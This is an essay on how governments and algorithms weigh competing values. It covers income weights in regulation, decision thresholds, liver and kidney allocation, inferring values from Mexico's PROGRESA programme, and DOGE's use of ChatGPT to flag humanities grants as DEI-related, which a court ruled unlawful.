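The American government adopted weights and then dropped them. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. This version was the first to suggest that agencies could weight costs and benefits by income, and it set η at 1.4. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke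 it and bring back the 2003 version (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). The order cited the cost of regulation and did not mention welfare weights. In April the office's director also revoked the companion guidance on public spending (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

The table applies these values to the council's £100 for the person on half the median income.

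| η | Source of the value | What the £100 counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unweighted analysis | £100 |
| 1 | British discounting guidance | £200 |
| 1.25 | Recommendation of the 2026 British review | £238 |
| 1.3 | British welfare weights | £246 |
| 1.4 | American guidance of 2023 | £264 |
| 1.5 | Top of the review's plausible range | £283 |

The £100 counts for more than the £180 under every official value above zero. If the alternative were £250 for the person on the median, it would count for more than the £100 under the British weight but for less under the former American weight.

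Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's*, criticizes the weights that the American formula gives to benefits at different incomes. With a median household income of $75,000, the formula counts a dollar of benefits as $4.66 for a household earning $25,000, 25 cents for one earning $200,000 and less than 3 cents for one earning $1 million. President Biden had promised not to raise income tax on households earning under $400,000, yet the formula discounted benefits at that income by 90%. Viscusi concludes that the weights reflected one administration's values, and had predicted that a Republican or centrist Democratic administration would remove them.

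He also argues that weights waste money. Suppose a household on $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000. The weighted value of protecting it from flooding is $116,400, so an agency could justify spending that much. Letting the house flood and paying the owner $70,700 would leave both the owner and whoever bears the cost $45,700 better off. The argument is sound if someone will make the payment. An agency that can build flood defences but cannot hand out cash has to choose between defences, and refusing to use weights then amounts to setting η at 0. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends weights as a way to make each recorded dollar represent the same amount of welfare for everyone. Its author worked on the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register.

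Official weights have had little influence on regulation so far. In *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026) examined 907 British, American and European Union analyses from 2016 to 2020. Only five used weights, all of them among the 489 British analyses, although the Treasury had encouraged weights since 2003 and asked analysts to justify leaving them out. Most of the five concerned transfers of income between richer and poorer groups. A government can therefore state its values precisely in guidance while its departments continue to make trade-offs without applying those values.

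### A threshold as an exchange rate

A model's threshold also contains a weight, whether or not anyone intended one. Suppose a correct flag gains B, a wrong flag costs C, and leaving a person alone counts as zero. Flagging someone who has a probability *p* of being a true case has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula that also includes the value of correctly leaving someone alone and the loss from missing a true case. It reduces to this one when both are zero.

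The formula can also be used to work out what trade-off a threshold implies. In the invented example of benefit advances, a threshold of 5% makes sense if catching one fraud is worth 19 needless checks, and a threshold of 20% makes sense if it is worth four. The higher threshold spared 11 honest people a check for each extra fraud it missed, so it was better for anyone who thinks catching a fraud is worth fewer than 11 needless checks.

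Using a single threshold also means assuming that a needless check harms every applicant equally. If the delay does twice as much harm to an applicant with no food in the house, C doubles, and the threshold for that applicant should rise from 5% to 2/21, or about 9.5%. A department may have good reasons to keep one threshold for everybody, such as simplicity or equal treatment, but doing so gives up some welfare.

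The threshold reflects the intended trade-off only if the scores are accurate. If they were, Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 would mean treating a needless investigation as about 1.3 times as bad as a justified one is good. But if a score of 0.56 meant only about a 9% chance that an investigation was justified, as the earlier calculation suggests, the city was acting as if one justified investigation did as much good as about ten needless ones did harm.

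In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson start from the position in American law that the state may detain a defendant before trial if the gain in safety outweighs the loss of liberty. They argue that the state must count the harm to the detainee in full, because it may not punish someone before trial. Let D be the harm of detention and K the harm of the crime it might prevent. Detaining someone who would have committed the crime has a net benefit of K − D, and detaining someone who would not have committed it does a net harm of D, so detention is justified only if the probability of the crime is above D/K. If a month in jail is half as bad as a serious assault, a judge should detain someone for a month only if the chance of preventing such an assault is above 50%. If the month is as bad as the assault, no probability short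 of certainty is enough.

To estimate the ratio, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

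The survey gives a government a new ratio for weighing jail against violent crime, but only if the government accepts the weight respondents give to each. Someone could object that a violent crime also frightens the victim's neighbours, or that jail also takes a parent away from a detainee's children. Narayanan describes a different objection, that locking people up for what they might do arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. This objection applies whatever the ratio or threshold.

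### A weight hidden in a time horizon

Since 2018 the UK has offered most livers from deceased donors to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score, which is an estimate of how long the patient would live with the transplant minus how long they would live without it. This is the expected-benefit principle from the housing example. The score counts only the first five years, and that limit is not a purely medical choice.

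Suppose that, over the next five years, a 30-year-old would live for three years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, while a 62-year-old would live for one year without it and 4.2 with it. The score counts a benefit of 1.6 years for the younger patient and 3.2 for the older, so the older patient gets the liver. Over a lifetime, though, the younger patient might gain 25 years and the older one ten. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), by Attia and colleagues, reports that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients and that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell.

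A five-year limit has a technical defence, since doctors can predict survival over five years more reliably than over thirty. It also has a moral one, because the older patient in the example is in more immediate danger. However, the limit gives every year after the fifth a weight of zero, which disadvantages younger patients most.

### Whether officials know their values in advance

Setting weights and thresholds requires someone to say beforehand how much of one aim to give up for a given gain in another. The political scientist Charles Lindblom denied that this is possible in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He described an administrator who has to move tenants out of buildings due for demolition, and who wants to empty the buildings promptly, find the tenants suitable homes, avoid friction with residents of the areas they move to, and rely on persuasion where possible. The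 administrator cannot work out from a ranking of these aims how much delay to accept for a given reduction in friction, and the answer changes with how much delay and friction there already is.

Lindblom thought people discover such preferences by comparing actual policies, and so choose their values and their policy together. They can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose, as in Coyle's example of business loans. For Lindblom, agreement on the policy itself is the practical test of whether it is good.

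Supporters of formal methods can accept much of this and reverse the order of work. Gupta and colleagues propose calculating the available options first, then letting the people involved choose among them. Using a German lending dataset, they plotted the lender's expected profit against the fairness of outcomes for different groups of applicants, and kept the options where neither could improve without making the other worse. When fairness meant doing as well as possible for the worst-off group, a lender that used different thresholds for different groups could keep about 98% of its maximum utility. When fairness meant eliminating inequality between groups, the lender kept less than 75%. Someone who had promised complete equality before seeing these results would not have known how much utility the lender would lose.

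This method lets officials compare concrete results, as Lindblom wanted, but only on the measures an analyst has chosen to calculate. If nobody has measured friction with the neighbours, the comparison will leave it out. Officials must also still choose among the options. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, points out that these run from high accuracy with little fairness to high fairness with much lower accuracy, and that there is no technical answer to which is best. An analyst could infer a weight from the option officials pick, or from their past policies, but that weight would describe their choice and could not guide it.

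### Values without a common measure

Some philosophers think the problem would remain even if officials knew their own minds. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that important values such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that no single standard measures them all. Joseph Raz made the idea precise in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), defining two options as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

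Raz tests whether two options are equal in value by slightly improving one of them. Suppose a council cannot say whether a new library is better or worse than a new hostel for homeless people. If the two were equal in value, adding one computer to the library would make it the better choice. But most people who were torn before would still be torn, so the options were not equal. A weighted sum cannot represent this judgement because it gives each option a number. Either one number is larger or the two are the same, and if they are the same, the smallest addition breaks the tie.

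Ruth Chang, by contrast, argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options can be compared, because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On her view, the choice between the library and the hostel can be based on reasons, but a single set of weights cannot represent parity either.

Governments have to divide their budgets, and every division implies some rate of exchange. That doesn't show that a council judged the two options to be equal at the margin, because people also choose between options they cannot rank. An analyst could make the formal method less demanding by using every η from 1 to 1.5 and recommending an option only if it wins at every value. The £100 for the poorer person then beats the £180, but against £250 it loses at 1.3 and wins at 1.4, so the analyst would recommend neither and leave the choice to the council.

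The HM Treasury guidance has a similar method for benefits that analysts cannot express in money. The analyst calculates a "switching value", the amount the unpriced benefit would have to be worth for the project to break even, and considers whether that amount is plausible. If a hostel costs £2 million more than its priced benefits, the council has to ask whether the dignity and safety of its residents are worth at least £2 million. Even without an exact price for dignity, the council has to compare dignity with money, which Raz would say is sometimes impossible. The guidance also forbids departments to reject a project just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a set threshold, and leaves ministers and other decision-makers to balance the remaining considerations.

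### Rights and historical entitlement

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to weighing rights against goals. He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. A government that gave rights a very large weight would still violate one person's right if doing so prevented two similar violations elsewhere. Nozick thought the government must not do this, because people are not resources for one another's benefit.

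A developer can easily put a constraint into a model. The program could maximise safety subject to a ban on detaining anyone whom the police have not charged, instead of subtracting some penalty for detention. No gain in safety would then justify an exception. Constraints are harder to apply when an action only risks violating a right, a difficulty for theories of rights that Nozick recognised. Any system of detention will sometimes hold an innocent person, so an absolute ban on detaining the innocent would require closing every jail. A government that permits detention at a 1% risk of error but not at 10% has chosen a threshold, and has to defend it as a threshold rather than as an absolute ban.

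His other objection is that a welfare function leaves out how people got their property. On his theory, a distribution of property is just if people acquired their holdings justly and transferred them voluntarily, whatever pattern results. A household's welfare weight depends only on its income, so it is the same for someone who earned a fortune and someone who stole one. A modeller could add a variable for how people got their money, but few records go back far enough. Applying Nozick's theory takes the same history, because the theory requires societies to rectify past injustice. He allowed that a rough rule for doing so might be to make the least well-off group as well off as possible. Where records are missing, a follower of Nozick could therefore support something close to the rule Rawls defended on other grounds.

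### Rawls's principles as an objective function

Buijsman uses the two principles of Rawls's theory to choose between fairness measures. The first guarantees everyone the same adequate set of basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, a condition called the difference principle. Liberty takes priority over opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle.

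Weights do not capture Rawls's order of priority. Even if liberty had a weight of a million, a large enough economic gain would outweigh a small loss of liberty, an exchange Rawls rules out. A program can follow the order by checking the principles one at a time and discarding any policy that fails on liberty before comparing incomes, but someone still has to define when a set of liberties is adequate.

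The difference principle looks easier to formalise. Gupta and colleagues write it as maximising the lowest average utility of any group, which corresponds to the welfare function above as η grows without limit and only the worst-off count. They compare it with an egalitarian objective, which minimises the differences between groups' average utilities. Suppose one lending policy gives two groups average benefits of 10 and 4, a second gives both groups 5, and a third gives both groups 3. The first policy has the highest total. The second and third tie under the egalitarian objective because both groups benefit equally, but the second scores highest under the Rawlsian objective.

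This formula differs from Rawls's principle in three ways. Rawls meant the principle for a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and economic system, not for a single lender's decisions. A bank could therefore satisfy the formula in a society he would have considered deeply unjust. Rawls also identified the least advantaged by their prospects over a whole life, whereas the formula looks at how one decision affects them. Finally, the formula uses group averages, which can rise while the poorest members of the group lose.

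Buijsman uses the theory more modestly. He asks which group is most vulnerable and which fairness measure affects it most. He cites research by Liu and colleagues showing that approving loans for the same share of applicants in each group can leave a poor group worse off, because more of its members receive loans they cannot repay. In that case, it is better to equalise the share of people who receive a loan they cannot afford. His method gives developers a reason for choosing a measure, but it requires them to predict the measure's long-term effects, which they cannot learn from the measure alone.

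Followers of Nozick or of an egalitarian theory would not accept a Rawlsian objective. Loi and Christen, whose proposal Buijsman discusses, try to accommodate people with different moral theories by scoring each algorithm on six moral principles and weighting the scores by the probability that each principle is true. Buijsman replies that there is no principled way to set the scores or the weights. Deciding how much to trust utilitarianism relative to egalitarianism may be harder than choosing between false positives and false negatives in a particular case, because it is a much more abstract question.

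## Learning values from past policy and from the public

Officials who cannot agree on weights might try to find them in data. An analyst can work out which values would explain an existing policy, or ask members of the public to make choices and fit a model to their answers.

### Recovering weights from a ranking

A programme may prioritise one household over another because that household would gain more, or because officials give its welfare more weight. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for telling these reasons apart.

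The analyst first estimates how much each household would gain from the benefit on each outcome, such as consumption or health, ideally using data from a randomised trial. To do this, the analyst compares households that received the benefit with similar ones that did not, for many kinds of household.

The analyst then looks for the welfare weights that best explain the ranking. Suppose a programme ranks household B, which would gain 6 units, above household A, which would gain 10. If the programme maximises weighted gains, then 6 × w(B) > 10 × w(A), so B's weight is more than 1.67 times A's. Suppose it also ranks A above a third household of the same type as B that would gain only 5 units. Then 5 × w(B) < 10 × w(A), so B's weight is less than twice A's. Thousands of such comparisons narrow the range further.

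The full model covers several outcomes at once:

value of helping household i = w(xᵢ) × (Σⱼ βⱼΔvᵢⱼ + α)

Here w is the welfare weight, which depends on the household's characteristics xᵢ. Δvᵢⱼ is the predicted gain on outcome j, βⱼ is the value of that outcome implied by the policy, and α is the value of giving the benefit regardless of what it achieves. Since real rankings contain mistakes, the model includes a random error, and the analyst chooses the weights that make the observed ranking most likely.

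In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues (2024) try to learn a policymaker's welfare function from past judgements. They assume that the function belongs to a family of formulas called power means, which includes both the average of everyone's utility and the utility of the worst-off person alone.

### What PROGRESA's ranking implied

Björkegren and colleagues applied their method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20, if they visited a doctor regularly or sent their children to school. A random draw decided which of 506 villages joined in 1998 and which waited until 2000, so researchers could measure the programme's effects. Within villages, the programme ranked households by a poverty score. Björkegren and colleagues estimated gains from 6,784 households and weights from the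 ranking of 7,767.

Indigenous households gained much more from the money, especially in consumption. The score placed them well ahead of others with similar characteristics, which looks like favouritism, but after the researchers allowed for the larger gains, the implied weight on an indigenous household was about 16% lower than on a comparable non-indigenous one (95% confidence interval 4% to 20% lower).

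The table gives the results on a logarithmic scale, where zero is neutral and a positive number favours households with the characteristic. The last two columns show the weights implied by a revised score that the government introduced in 2003, and the median answers from the researchers' 2023 survey of Mexican residents.

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents' weight |
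|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Higher income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

The researchers also calculated how the programme would have ranked households if it had given each one the same weight. Indigenous households would have had a priority of 1.987, more than three times the actual figure on this scale. A critic who saw only the actual ranking could therefore accuse the programme of favouring indigenous households, even though equal weights would have given them higher priority.

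The method also estimates how much value the policy implicitly placed on different outcomes. About 55% of the implied value came from giving households the money at all, 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling, although the programme's documents emphasised both. Parents decide how to spend the money, so the weight on an outcome measures how far the government's priorities differ from theirs. A weight near zero on schooling could mean that the government valued schooling as much as parents did. The large weight on consumption suggests that the government valued it more than households did, which economists call paternalism.

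### The assumptions behind the weights

The method needs some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much weight officials give it. Without them, an analyst could explain any ranking by weights alone and would learn nothing about the value of outcomes. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the detailed mix of ages and sexes in a household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affected its gains but not its weight.

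This assumption can fail. Suppose officials favour needy families for reasons that the data do not record, and needy families also spend more of the grant on food. Analysts using the method could then conclude that officials value food consumption, when they actually value helping the needy. The method also assumes that the programme affected no unmeasured outcome that officials value.

The sign of the main result depends on how the analyst measures gains. The researchers counted consumption in logarithms, which makes an extra peso worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. When they counted it in pesos, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive, but it was still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. Choosing between logarithms and pesos means choosing between η = 1 and η = 0 in the welfare function, so the analyst has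 to make one value judgement before inferring another from the data. The safer conclusion is that the ranking exaggerates how much the programme favoured indigenous households.

The weights also don't show what anyone intended. PROGRESA's analysts built the score by finding household characteristics that predicted low income, before the trial measured who gained most. The weight on indigenous households may be a by-product of that calculation. Björkegren and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as values "consistent with" the policy, and note that policymakers may have had different beliefs about its effects.

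### From pairwise choices to a model of a person

Surveys of the public avoid the problem of guessing what officials believed. Few people could say how many extra years of life would outweigh a patient's having a child to look after, but most can choose between two patients. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney and fitted a model to each person's answers:

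log [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σₖ βₖ × (A's value on feature k − B's value on feature k)

Suppose one participant's answers give a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.5 to each dependant. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependants, while patient B would gain 10 years and has one. A's advantage is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the participant has about a 62% chance of choosing A. The model can also predict the participant's choices between new pairs of patients, as long as the patients differ only on features the survey included.

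Researchers can save time with active learning, in which software picks each question based on the previous answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the method's effectiveness depends on the model's assumptions and on how much a person's answers vary.

### Kidney exchange

Some patients have a relative or friend who will donate a kidney but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and software searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public preferences to break these ties.

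The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name patient characteristics that an allocation policy morally ought, and ought not, to consider. They kept the three categories that people most often said should count: age, health-related behaviour and general health. They used these to create eight fictional patients, who were aged 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major illness. Another 289 people then chose between patients in all 28 possible pairs.

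The 30-year-old who drank rarely and had no other illness won 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer won 6%. The researchers pooled the answers into one score per patient. The top patient's score was more than four times the runner-up's, but this reflects how seldom people preferred the runner-up, not how much more important it is to save the top patient. The survey also did not ask anyone to choose between one patient and two. For these reasons, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between sets of swaps that allowed the maximum number of transplants.

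In 20 simulations of five years each, the usual software matched about 62% of patients of every type. When the software used the scores as a tiebreaker, the overall share stayed the same, but the most favoured type received a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made very little difference, so the results in this setting depended much more on the public's ranking than on the exact scores.

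### Models that vote on food donations

Pooling everyone's answers hides their disagreements. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, instead built a separate model for each participant. They spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build models of how they thought the service should choose recipients. For every donation, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings by a voting method and explains its recommendations to the staff.

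Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs and considered the combined algorithm fair. In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers without reducing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's managers made decisions. But Lee and colleagues found that the way they asked people to build a model may have influenced the beliefs it recorded.

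The software combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives a recipient more points the higher a model ranks it. Suppose five models rank three recipients, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third:

| Recipient | Rank in three models | Rank in two models | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food pantry | 1st | 3rd | 6 |
| Shelter | 2nd | 1st | 7 |
| School | 3rd | 2nd | 2 |

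The shelter wins, although three of the five models rank the pantry above it. If the school closes for the day, first place is worth one point and second place nothing, so the pantry wins by three points to two. The result changes even though every model still ranks the pantry and the shelter in the same order as before.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every such difficulty. Suppose there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. Arrow required a rule to produce a consistent overall ranking, to place one option above another whenever everyone does, and to rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two. Any rule that meets all these conditions lets one person's ranking decide the result, regardless of everyone else's. The Borda rule gives no one that power,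 but it violates the last condition, which is why the school could affect the choice between the pantry and the shelter.

A social welfare function avoids the theorem's result by comparing how much different people gain or lose, which rankings do not show. Pairwise choices can show that one volunteer prefers the shelter and another the pantry, but not which of them has more at stake. Someone therefore has to choose a voting rule, and that choice can determine who gets the food even when the five models stay the same.

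### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, had an AI system design the policy itself. They used an investment game with real money. In each round, one of four players received 10 coins and the other three received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four received 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule divided it among them.

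The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the rule that won the most votes from these players. To test the AI's rule, they had new groups of people play under it and under a rival rule, then vote for the one they wanted to play under again. The main experiment had 2,508 participants.

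| Rival rule | How it divided the fund | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | According to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It did not win a majority against the liberal egalitarian rule when the richest player had 10 coins and the others had 2 each, but its 47.4% share of the vote was not reliably different from an even split. The researchers also trained 61 former players as referees to divide the fund and paid them for each vote they won. In a separate test with 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule to the human referees.

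Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win majority votes could sacrifice a minority. In their game the minority was the richest player, who had some protection because they could withhold contributions. Another rule, trained on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings, paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, everyone lost money, and most participants preferred the original AI rule. A poor minority with nothing to withhold would not have this leverage over a government.

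A vote for a rule also doesn't necessarily mean that the voter thinks it is fair. Someone could reasonably think one rule is fairer but vote for the other because it would leave them better off. Participants answered separate questions about fairness and personal benefit after voting.

### Asking people about fairness itself

Researchers have also studied public views on the fairness measures that governments must choose between. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked people to choose between pairs of algorithms, then identified the mathematical definition of fairness that best matched their choices. In scenarios about predicting crime and skin cancer, that definition was statistical parity. This gives officials evidence about which disparities people notice or mind, but it does not answer Hedden's objection to requiring statistical parity when base rates differ.

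Other research suggests that what people consider fair varies with the group and the setting. Lee and colleagues describe a study of how to divide tasks in which some groups wanted random assignment, some wanted to satisfy everyone's preferences to a similar degree, and others wanted to consider both people's preferences and how long each task took. A city that used a survey about one service to choose a fairness measure for another could therefore adopt a view that its residents do not hold.

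### Whether people give the same answer twice

Most surveys include each question only once, so they cannot show whether people would answer differently a week later. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to attend up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeated six of the kidney comparisons throughout, changing only the order of the patients and their features. In their larger study, they analysed responses from 52 people who had each answered at least 300 questions.

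People gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on average in the three comparisons where almost everyone agreed, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time in the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people answered all six consistently. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. They changed their answers more often when the weights estimated for them made the two patients nearly equal.

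The researchers also fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time. Models of a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, so part of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 answers. The rest suggests that people changed how they weighed the features from day to day.

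This instability should matter less in a big survey if people change their answers at random, because the changes would largely cancel out, though Boerstler and colleagues did not test this. Averaging helps less in a system like WeBuildAI, where each model is supposed to represent a particular person. And even when a respondent barely prefers one patient to the other, that choice can decide who gets the kidney.

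### From "people choose this" to "this is fair"

Even with perfectly stable data, the values learned from a past policy may be unjust, because the method recovers the values of a discriminatory policy as readily as those of a fair one. If Mexico had used the weights implied by PROGRESA's 1999 ranking to design a new programme, it would have again given indigenous households a lower weight, one that perhaps no official ever chose.

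People's preferences may also reflect unfair circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that people often stop wanting what they cannot have. A claimant who is used to waiting months for a decision may say in a survey that a three-week delay is fair, while someone who has never had to wait may find three days unacceptable. In a model trained on both answers, the claimant's low expectations would count in favor of making claimants wait. But an official who dismisses answers as the product of hardship could ignore poor people whenever they disagree with him. He would need evidence that the claimant would answer differently after experiencing faster decisions, which a single survey cannot provide.

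Researchers' own decisions also influence the answers. Freedman and colleagues mentioned age as an example when they asked which characteristics should count, and 80 of their 100 participants then named it. The researchers think the example probably affected the result. They also recruited participants from an online marketplace and say that a real exchange should consult patients, donors and surgeons. It is not obvious how much say each group should have. The researchers point out that medical training does not seem especially helpful for judging how much it should count that a patient has small children.

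Freedman and colleagues also left race out of the survey, because most participants did not consider it an acceptable reason to prioritise patients. If they had included it, the model might have learned to use it. People's individual choices can violate a general principle they hold, and data on those choices do not show which should prevail. Following the principle is easy to defend, but it meant deciding in advance that some possible choices would be mistakes.

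### Using learned values to audit a decision

Officials can still use learned values as evidence despite these objections. Koster and colleagues describe their method as a way to design proposals and reject the idea of "AI government", leaving elected representatives to decide what to implement. Freedman and colleagues likewise do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, but their simulation is useful to someone considering such a policy because it shows that the burden would fall on patients who are already hard to match.

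Björkegren and colleagues propose using their method for a "value audit", which compares the values a policy implies with those that officials or the public say they hold. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), written for a general audience, they suggest that a local charity could audit a proposed vaccine allocation and present the results at a public hearing, without needing the government's permission. The charity would still need good estimates of who benefits, which usually come from a trial.

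In PROGRESA's case, the audit found that the surveyed residents slightly favoured indigenous households, while the 1999 ranking did not. VoxDev says that such a mismatch "can then be corrected", but this assumes that the residents' view should override the policy. An official might instead think that a government should weight all households equally. The researchers calculate that these two positions lead to similar rankings. The residents' values would have given indigenous households a priority of 2.289, compared with 1.987 under equal weights and 0.606 in the actual programme. Either change would also have raised consumption by about 1.5% on average. Supporters of both views could therefore agree to move indigenous households up the list, much as Lindblom's administrators agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose.

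## Asking a language model to apply a contested concept

The kidney and food-donation projects needed people's choices and a list of features before they could model anyone's values. An official can ask a large language model whether a claimant is deserving, a household is needy or a decision is fair without collecting either, and without anyone defining a measure or setting a weight. How the model applies "needy" then depends on its training and the wording of the question.

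### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American federal agency that funds books, archives, museums and research. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

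In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the connection of each grant awarded under President Biden with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. They had little official guidance on what the words meant. According to The Preamble's *ChatGPT Killed $100 Million in Grants*, the orders hardly described DEI, and one did not define "diversity" or "equity".

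In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, took over the review. Both were in their twenties and had no previous experience of government, grants or judging work in the humanities. Before they met the agency's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "indigenous" and "equality", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

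Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. With each description he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The Independent's *DOGE staffer who flagged grants to reject for ‘DEI’ struggles to define* (2026) reports that he also struggled to define it when lawyers questioned him. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

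ChatGPT answered "Yes" for all of these projects:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
|---|---|
| Documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | The event significantly affected Black civil rights |
| Whaling museum's pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton | The museum wants an "inclusive" experience |
| New edition of surviving Roman laws | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
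| Recordings of Boston Pops concerts | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| History of the plastics industry's influence on cities | The industry influenced city officials and waste management |

Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice and spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

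### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. The government had withdrawn money because of the views it thought the projects expressed, which violated freedom of speech. It had cancelled grants because of characteristics such as race, religion and sex, which violated equal protection. DOGE had also made the decisions, although Congress had given it no power over the grants. The court ordered the government to withdraw every termination notice and restore the grants, according to the Authors Guild, another plaintiff.

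The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and then adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the AI that wrote them.

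She thought many of the classifications were incoherent but held that this did not affect the result, because the officials had set out to remove projects they associated with disfavoured ideas. On her reasoning, the cancellations would have been unlawful even if the model had identified DEI perfectly.

Collins (2026) reported the next day, in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, that it was not yet clear whether the government would appeal. The scholarly associations already had a separate appeal under way over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, with a hearing due on 29 May 2026 (ACLS, 2026).

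### What the officials delegated

The court decided who was responsible for the classifications. Whether the officials had delegated a judgement is a different question, and the answer varies between the parts of the decision:

| Question | Who settled it |
|---|---|
| Should grants connected with DEI end? | The president |
| How strong must the connection be? | Fox, by writing "at all" |
| Is a short description enough evidence? | Fox and Cavanaugh |
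| What counts as DEI? | ChatGPT, one description at a time |
| Are the answers good enough to act on? | Fox and Cavanaugh |

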